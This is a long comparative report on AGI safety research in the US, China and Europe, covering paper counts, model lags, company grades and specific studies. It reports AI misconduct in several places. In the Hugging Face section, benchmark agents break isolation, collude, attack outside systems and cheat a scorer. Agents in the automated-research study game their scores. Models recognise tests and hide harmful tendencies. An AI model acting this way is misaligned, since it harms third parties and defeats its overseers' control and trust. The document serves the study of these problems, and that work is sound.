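# AGI safety research in the United States, China and Europe: national strengths and how they might be combined

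## What is being compared, and what combining it could mean

AGI safety research is technical work on preventing serious harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Universities, companies and government institutes in the United States, China and Europe do much of it, under different laws and with very unequal access to money, computing power and advanced models. Here, Europe means the European Union, the United Kingdom and the other European countries that share their research programmes.

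An evaluation from July 2026 drew on all three regions. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Weights are the trained parameters of a model, and anyone who has them can run, study and alter the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to know before then how good Kimi K3 was at breaking into computers, and they published their results jointly (CAISI, 2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, came from Carnegie Mellon University in the US. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. The other test, "The Last Ones", is one of AISI's simulated corporate networks, with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps that would take a human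 expert roughly 20 hours.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the most cyber-capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one run out of ten. The institutes pointed out that the network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an entry point that was built in on purpose. They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

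Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has since tested its model GLM-5.3 on the American benchmark. The model scored 54.4%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the cyber risk. Z.ai's results also list Kimi K3 at 32.2%, almost exactly the institutes' figure, so either the test gives consistent results when different groups run it or Z.ai reused a published score.

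### The kinds of research

Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is narrower than some other definitions because it counts only paid work, and stricter because systems must outperform humans, not just match them. Researchers mostly study frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, and assume that their findings will apply to stronger systems. They may not, because a more capable system could, for example, behave well only when it detects a test.

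*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines technical AI safety as research in computer science, engineering, mathematics and similar subjects that makes AI systems safer or provides methods for governing them. The relevant harms are accidents, misuse and loss of human control. Five kinds of work matter most for comparing regions.

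Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use those ratings to train it towards the answers people prefer. This technique also makes models more useful, so such a safety advance can also be a commercial one.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model by studying its internal computations. They usually need the weights, so openly published models matter more to them than to most other researchers.

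An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. The Kimi K3 tests measured what the model can do, with a side finding about what it can be stopped from doing.

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use of a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and ban abusers. AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why most of these safeguards fail once the weights are public. Screening, monitoring and bans require control over access to the model, and a user who has the weights can often train the refusals away.

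Verification means using technical methods to check a claim about an AI system, its training or its computing hardware. For example, a government might want to confirm, without seeing the model itself, that a foreign data centre is not training a larger model than its owner has declared.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, prints both English words. His newsletter, ChinAI, does so in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, its account of a report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. The affiliations of the report's four authors include the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They discuss failures of "value alignment",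 a term Western safety researchers also use, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. As a case of information pollution, they also discuss a news platform that blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI-generated content.

Official usage of *anquan* also covers politics. China's 2023 interim rules for generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit them from generating content that incites subversion of state power. To comply with *anquan* requirements, a Chinese company must therefore censor content as well as do work that a British or American laboratory would call safety.

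English usage has also changed. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyber-attacks. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". The network that links such institutes began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By July 2026 it had met in Seoul as the "International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", according to AISI. The new names are weak evidence that the work has changed, since the Kimi K3 evaluation would have fitted either institute's old title.

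Because "safety" is ambiguous, a Chinese and a British body could agree to assess Kimi K3 "for safety" and then test for different things. The first version of CAICT's safety benchmark, in April 2024, included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, a model's habit of stating falsehoods with confidence. A Chinese assessor who followed that update would measure how often Kimi K3 makes things up, while a British assessor would test whether it can take over a network and whether it refuses to try. The model could do well on one assessment and badly on the other, even though both bodies had complied with the agreement. Specifying the harm and the test in the agreement would avoid this.

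### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

"Working together" also needs a careful definition. Bucknall and colleagues use *coordination* for parties that acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and then pursue them separately and in parallel. *Collaboration* is the joint pursuit of shared goals, and *cooperation* covers both. They admit that there is little scholarly consensus on these terms, and other authors use them differently.

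Bucknall and colleagues give the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024 as their example of coordination. In it, ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, but took on no joint task. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise in which staff of the US and UK institutes worked together. Joint testing usually requires showing a partner at least one model, dataset or method, which signing a statement does not. Sharing these can leak secrets or strengthen a rival, risks that Bucknall and colleagues go on to analyse.

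By these definitions, the Kimi K3 evaluation was a collaboration between the United States and the United Kingdom. China's part is harder to classify. Moonshot released the model that was evaluated, but the published assessment names no Chinese partner. Much of the exchange between the regions works this way, with one side publishing a model, a benchmark or a paper and the other using it without asking. Because this requires no trust or agreement, it can continue when governments are on bad terms. But the side using the work has no say in what the other publishes and no access to anything it holds back.

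One-way sharing can also be deliberate. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues count this as cooperation because both sides gained from fewer accidents and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

### Who builds the strongest models

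What each region can study, and what it would be giving away, depends heavily on whose models are ahead. In late November 2026, American companies held the top places on every notable broad ranking. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks.

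Europe's position depends on whether Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, counts as European. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, states that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, but its table lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under both the United States and the United Kingdom. The French firm Mistral is the main contender among wholly European companies. Its Medium 3 model, from May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, below the 139.3 of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. Mistral has since released the weights of a newer model, Large 4, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported in November 2026.

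A model's lag is usually expressed as the number of months before its release that the leaders reached the same score. Epoch AI calculates this from its Capabilities Index, an aggregate of many benchmarks. CAISI and AISI use their own tests, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covers CAISI's result for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry, gives the most recent figure for cyber skills.

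| Source | Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models against the US frontier, general index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro against leading US models, five fields | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
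| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber only | Second half of 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag overlap. But they are different quantities, and the two Epoch averages cover different periods, so the drop from seven months to four does not show that China nearly halved its lag.

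The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests chosen. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, partly on private tests, where the model did worse than DeepSeek's own report had suggested. AISI found the same model five months behind on short cyber tasks, but in the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not itself at the cyber frontier. Popularity rankings give a different result. On 17 July 2026 Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The institutes' cyber results appeared six days later. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported Stanford University's figure of a 2.7% performance gap, but a percentage of a score cannot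 be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise.

The lag is also less certain than a single number implies. Models come out at intervals, so a trailing model rarely matches an earlier leader exactly. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, choosing the nearest leader above or below it will understate or overstate the lag. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, while GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 only narrowly beat, was more than eight months old. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

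Other errors have a known direction. Epoch dates models by public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds two months to correct for this, which is a personal estimate. AISI expects that its own figure slightly overstates the gap, because its staff did not tune their set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models. It also warns that its figure cannot be used to predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the unusually large jumps in cyber skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Six or seven months is a reasonable central figure for late 2026, though it is more likely to be too small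 than too large.

Some Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation, so the lag also doesn't measure what Chinese developers could do alone. ChinaTalk cites a calculation by the think tank IFP that American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a 13-month lead, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence for the effect of distillation is thin.

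AISI treats the open-weight lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before similar abilities spread without safeguards. The lag also limits outside research, because an interpretability team in Paris or Shanghai that has no arrangement with an American laboratory can study the internals only of models about half a year behind the leaders in ability.

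## How national strength in safety research is measured

Safety research has no equivalent of the test scores that analysts use to estimate how far one model trails another. People comparing countries instead count published papers, look at who co-writes them, or grade companies on the safety work they disclose. The United States ranks first among the three regions on nearly every measure. The order of the other two varies by measure, and China's rank changes the most.

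### Counting safety papers

The main international count of safety papers is on the *AI safety* page of the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. The latest edition counts 11,829 papers from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation. Germany followed with 2,588 and the UK with 2,471.

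These numbers depend on what counts as safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes work on robustness (whether a system still works on unfamiliar or hostile inputs), explainability, unwanted bias, monitoring and alignment. The definition excludes most policy research and papers that only make a system more accurate. A paper on helping a self-driving car recognise a defaced stop sign counts as much as one on whether a language model deceives its testers. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, ranks eighth among companies, with 93 papers, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. The Observatory warns that people concerned mainly with longer-term risks may have a different body of research in mind.

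The Emerging Technology Observatory uses a classifier to identify safety papers in its database. To develop it, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and labelled each one as safety research or not. According to the Observatory's *Documentation* of the database, other researchers independently labelled 256 of these papers and agreed with the staff on 75% of them. When the Observatory tested the classifier, 73% of the papers it tagged were safety research in the staff's judgement, and it found 80% of the papers that staff considered safety research. With errors of that size, Germany's lead of 117 papers over the UK is too small to be meaningful. America's lead of about 5,000 over China is probably real, unless the errors strongly favour one country.

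China's total is also too low, by an unknown amount, because the counts cover only papers with an English title or abstract. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* attributes this limit to Chinese policies that have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain.

### How the ranking changes

A country's total number of safety papers measures the volume of its work. Dividing that total by the number of all its AI papers shows how much of its AI research concerns safety. Citations show how much other researchers use the work. The last column gives the percentage of a country's safety papers that are among the most-cited 10% for their year. Both percentage columns are calculated from the Emerging Technology Observatory's counts.

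| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Safety as a share of its AI papers | Citations per safety paper | Share of its safety papers in the most-cited 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 48.1 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 35.5 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 32.3 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 37.8 | 12.7% |
| France | 1,159 | 2.9% | 32.0 | under 9% |
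| Italy | 1,047 | 2.5% | 25.5 | 9.6% |

China ranks second of the six in number of safety papers but last in the share of its AI papers that are about safety, at 1.5%. The share is a reasonable guide to priorities but a poor guide to capacity. China published about 460,000 AI papers in these years, against 262,000 for the United States, so even this small share gives it more safety papers than Germany and the UK combined. The American share has barely changed from the 5% that Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported for 2017 to 2021.

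China has fewer citations per paper than the United States and the UK, partly because its papers are newer. Chinese output of safety papers grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American output, so Chinese papers have had less time on average to collect citations. Comparing each paper only with others from the same year removes most of this effect, and China is then almost level with the United States, at 13.5% against 13.9%. Tsinghua University in Beijing has 145 papers in the most-cited group, more than any other organisation. Carnegie Mellon has 126.

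American papers in the most-cited group still average more citations than Chinese ones, at 235 to 172, although the papers' ages affect this comparison too. Those American papers account for about two-thirds of all citations to American safety research, so the country's high average is a poor guide to how often its typical paper is cited.

Europe as a whole is harder to rank, because adding up national totals would count a Franco-German paper twice. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier edition covering 2018 to 2023, treated Europe as a bloc. It found that 30% of safety papers had American authors, 18% had European authors and 12% had Chinese authors. Among the most-cited papers, the figures were 44%, 17% and 18%. Europe was thus clearly ahead of China in the number of papers and about level with it in highly cited ones.

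The editions are a poor guide to change over time. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, the first of them, gave the United States 40% of safety papers for 2017 to 2022. The next edition gave it 30%, and the latest gives it 21%. At least part of this fall comes from changes in the data. The second edition's 30% share of roughly 45,000 papers is about 13,500 American papers. The latest edition contains only 11,829, even though it replaced 2018 with 2024 and the field was growing. The most likely explanation is the more accurate data on authors' employers mentioned in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The growth rates within the latest edition are better evidence that China is catching up.

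### A narrower count for China

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts far fewer papers because it uses a stricter rule. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) includes only papers and preprints that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and dealt with large models or AI models for scientific research. It counted nearly 15 a month over the six months before its publication in May 2024, up from 6 a month over the preceding seven months.

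The Observatory's total for China averages about 94 a month over 2019 to 2024. The periods and search methods differ, but most of the gap probably comes from work on systems that Concordia deliberately excludes. Concordia's figure is therefore more relevant to a comparison of AGI safety research. However, its selection rule is part of the reason it found little Chinese interpretability research, much of which uses smaller models.

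More recently, Concordia reported that monthly output rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. This rise is not measured from the earlier figure of 15 papers a month, because more than a year separates the two periods. Concordia counts only Chinese papers, so its figures can show how fast the Chinese field is growing but not how it ranks against other countries.

### Joint papers and researchers who move

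Co-authorship shows where researchers already work together. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the UK in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers, and remained the largest. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series ends before the recent surge in safety research. A large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

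The newer figures cover AI research in general. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) uses the Observatory's data to report that Chinese and American researchers wrote more than 46,000 papers together over a decade, more than researchers from any other pair of countries. The UK was a distant second among China's partners.

China ranks first among American researchers' partners partly because it publishes so many safety papers. It produced 2.7 times as many as the UK between 2019 and 2024, so American researchers choosing partners at random would work with Chinese colleagues much more often than with British ones. The Observatory credits a joint paper in full to each country, so the American and Chinese totals in the table include some of the same papers.

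The Observatory assigns papers to countries by the researchers' employer, not their nationality or training. If a researcher earns her doctorate at Tsinghua and then joins Stanford, her Stanford papers count as American. This is a reasonable way to measure where work happens, but it does not show who trained the people doing it. Concordia's list of leading Chinese safety groups includes some with strong American ties. One is a team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, whose relevant work came from researchers based in the United States. Another is Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company.

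The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since the 2010s. The figure covers all of AI and describes new arrivals, not the much larger number already in the country. If the decline continues, it will affect paper counts only slowly, as people who would have published from American universities publish from elsewhere.

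### Work that never becomes a paper

Paper counts favour universities, whose researchers need publications for their careers. A company engineer who builds a system for detecting misuse, or a secure environment for testing AI agents, may never write it up. The company may also have good reason to keep the details secret, since a description of a safeguard can help people get around it. Paper counts therefore probably understate American strength the most, because American companies run the most capable models and so have the most work of this kind to do.

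Government testing is also hard to count. The American and British institutes published their evaluation of Kimi K3 on their own websites, and a database built mainly from journals and preprint servers may well miss it. Tests that involve classified information about weapons or cyber-attacks may never be published. The Emerging Technology Observatory says it cannot know how much hidden military and commercial research exists, or how including it would change the results.

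Paper counts are also a poor measure of how many people can make a living from safety research. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that China has few paid careers in AI safety outside poorly funded doctoral study.

### Grading the companies

Some organisations try to fill the gap by examining companies directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, publishes the best-known comparison. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them on the American scale from A to F. The scores in the table run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The index covers six domains, one of which is "Current harms".

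| Company | Home | Overall grade and score | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | C- | No |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D- | No |
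| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | No |

If Google DeepMind counts as American, the American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, while Mistral, the only European company graded, scores 0.33. If DeepMind counts as European, Europe's average rises above China's, to 1.17. The regional averages mean little because they cover so few companies, and xAI's failing grade shows how much practice varies within one country.

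The index also mostly measures corporate conduct. Only one of its 37 indicators covers a company's technical safety research, while others cover whistleblowing, military use and public policy. A company could do excellent research and still score badly because it has no published safety framework. National law affects the grades too. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation, not to the companies' own safety leadership.

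The five companies that answered the institute's survey hold the top five places. Firms that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the graders more evidence, and taking part is one of the indicators. Some of the gap between Meta and DeepSeek may therefore reflect openness more than safety. The grades for current harms support this reading. That domain includes benchmarks that outsiders can run directly on the models, and Z.ai and Alibaba score higher in it than Meta and xAI.

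### Counting published test results

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, published a count of the safety results that Chinese AI companies disclose. It covered 857 models that nine companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, 31 of the models had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis did not count general statements that a company had tested a model.

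The 3.6% is low partly because of how SemiAnalysis counted. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic-language account of the study, explains that the total includes 116 research models and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes. A company that released one model in eight sizes and published tests for only the largest would score one out of eight. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because they name and divide their releases differently. It also stressed that a lack of published results does not mean nobody ran a test.

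Concordia counted developers instead of releases and found that five out of ten Chinese developers had reported results. The two findings are compatible, since those five companies could each have reported results for only a few releases. SemiAnalysis's count is more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular model, while Concordia's is better for judging how many Chinese companies have begun to publish results.

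SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but the American percentage might also be low if every small and experimental release were counted. SemiAnalysis's more telling finding was that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber-attacks, biological risks and loss of control. Differences in naming and model sizes cannot explain this, though developers may have run tests that they did not publish.

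Government rules also affect what companies disclose. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* how Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found. The company later took the list down and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state databases. Colville also found that Chinese companies report some safety problems in their technical papers, including agents that crashed internal infrastructure. An outsider who looked only for published test scores would miss these disclosures.

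## What the United States contributes

The main American advantage in AGI safety research is access to the most capable models. American companies build them, and only their employees can study their internals. An outside researcher who pays to use a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude sends it text and gets text back. A researcher inside Anthropic can also read the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, change them and see the effect. She can compare versions from different stages of training, including unreleased ones, and train a new one to test an idea. She may also have far more computing power than a university could afford.

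### Reading what a model does not write

In July 2026 a team at Anthropic used this access to look for concepts that a model represents internally but leaves out of its answer (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The team worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked its key results on two other Claude models.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and updates the list in many successive layers before it produces the next word. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the numbers at one layer would shift the words the model produces, either immediately or later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts to remove whatever was peculiar to one text. In symbols, they calculated a matrix for each layer ℓ:

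J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the model's internal state at layer ℓ and position t in the text, h_final,t′ is the state at the last layer at the same or a later position, and E is the average over positions and prompts. Researchers can use this matrix, called the Jacobian lens, to convert an internal state into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output. Calculating the matrix requires the model's weights, which Anthropic does not publish.

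In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer component of the internal state with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part the lens captures and the rest. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's five most likely on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

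The results on testing matter most for safety. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that had been hidden. A test score alone would not reveal these tendencies, so the method could help with systems that behave well only when they detect a test. The method covers only concepts that fit into a single token (a word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary), and Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the underlying structure only approximately.

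Outsiders can use the method but cannot check the results on Claude. A Hugging Face post, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the French neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that they had several rounds of exchange with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey before publication, and that the study changed partly in response to their questions. This was a useful collaboration between Europe and the United States, but it depended on Anthropic's willingness to answer.

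### Using models to do alignment research

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether AI agents can do some of the work of alignment researchers. It covered ten ways in which models go wrong, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open-weight model on one chip, and received a score. The agents could also see and build on one another's results.

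The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed. It was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve on the original model in every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical skill or ability to follow instructions. For each failure, they also hid one benchmark from the agents.

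On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

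Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours methods that scored well by chance. The strongest researchers at leading companies might also have done better than the 28 in the study. The study is good evidence that agents can supply many promising methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour each compared with the $150 paid to a human researcher, but much weaker evidence that they are better at research than humans.

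Most of this work did not need inside access. Chen and colleagues published their code, and running five agents for 48 hours would cost a little under $1,000 at their hourly rate, plus the cost of the training chips. A university with access to Claude could repeat the work, but Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. The study also relied on Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen was the model under repair for three of the ten failures, and two longer runs on all ten failures together used one model from Alibaba and one from Z.ai.

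One experiment required access to an unreleased Anthropic model. The team had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, before that version had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only those ten failures, so the result does not mean that 2,400 examples could replace the company's full alignment training.

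The approach also needs a trustworthy score, which much alignment research lacks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, partly to avoid this problem. Even so, they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of those attempts became a reported result.

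### Evaluators, donors and universities

The United States also has non-profits that study frontier models without building them. METR, based in California, tests what AI agents can do and how they behave. Redwood Research, also in California, is known for work on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers. Researchers in this field test their monitoring methods on models that play the part of a saboteur.

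METR accepts free access to companies' models but no payment for assessing them, so it needs other income. Philanthropy pays for much of the safety research done outside companies and government. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has long been the largest donor. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. This funding supports careers that barely exist in China, but relying so heavily on one donor makes the field vulnerable to a change in that donor's priorities.

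University groups produce much of the published research and many of the tests, such as Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench. Some academics also get access to the companies. Chen worked on the study of automated researchers through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley. Such arrangements give access to people who aren't company staff, but the company still chooses who gets it.

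### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident in July 2026 showed how much outside evaluators can do when a company gives them access. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they discovered a shared software repository, and about 1,200 used it to exchange messages. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

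OpenAI invited in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. Their METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), details the terms of the invitation.

| | What the investigators had | What they lacked, or had agreed to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents involved | The internal research model behind about 95% of them |
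| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts with raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Message boards used in training since May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| Questions | What the agents did, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid their actions | How training produced the behaviour, whether safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's fixes would |

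The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it supplied a broader set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. The investigators then traced who had written 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a meaningful check on whether the data was complete. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not altered the transcripts, and saw no sign that it had.

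Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too long for three people to read, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning and cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions. It stands by its findings, but an investigator that depends on future invitations has a reason to soften its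 criticism.

### A small federal centre

The US government's own testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called CAISI when it evaluated Kimi K3. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that the new name follows a September 2026 order from President Trump telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

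According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary testing agreements with companies and concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour and represents American interests against "burdensome" foreign regulation. That last task could make it an awkward partner for European regulators. A NIST presentation from March 2026 listed five priorities for the centre, three of them about spreading American AI or tracking competition with China. None mentioned alignment or loss of control, although the centre's staff have published work on agents that cheat in evaluations.

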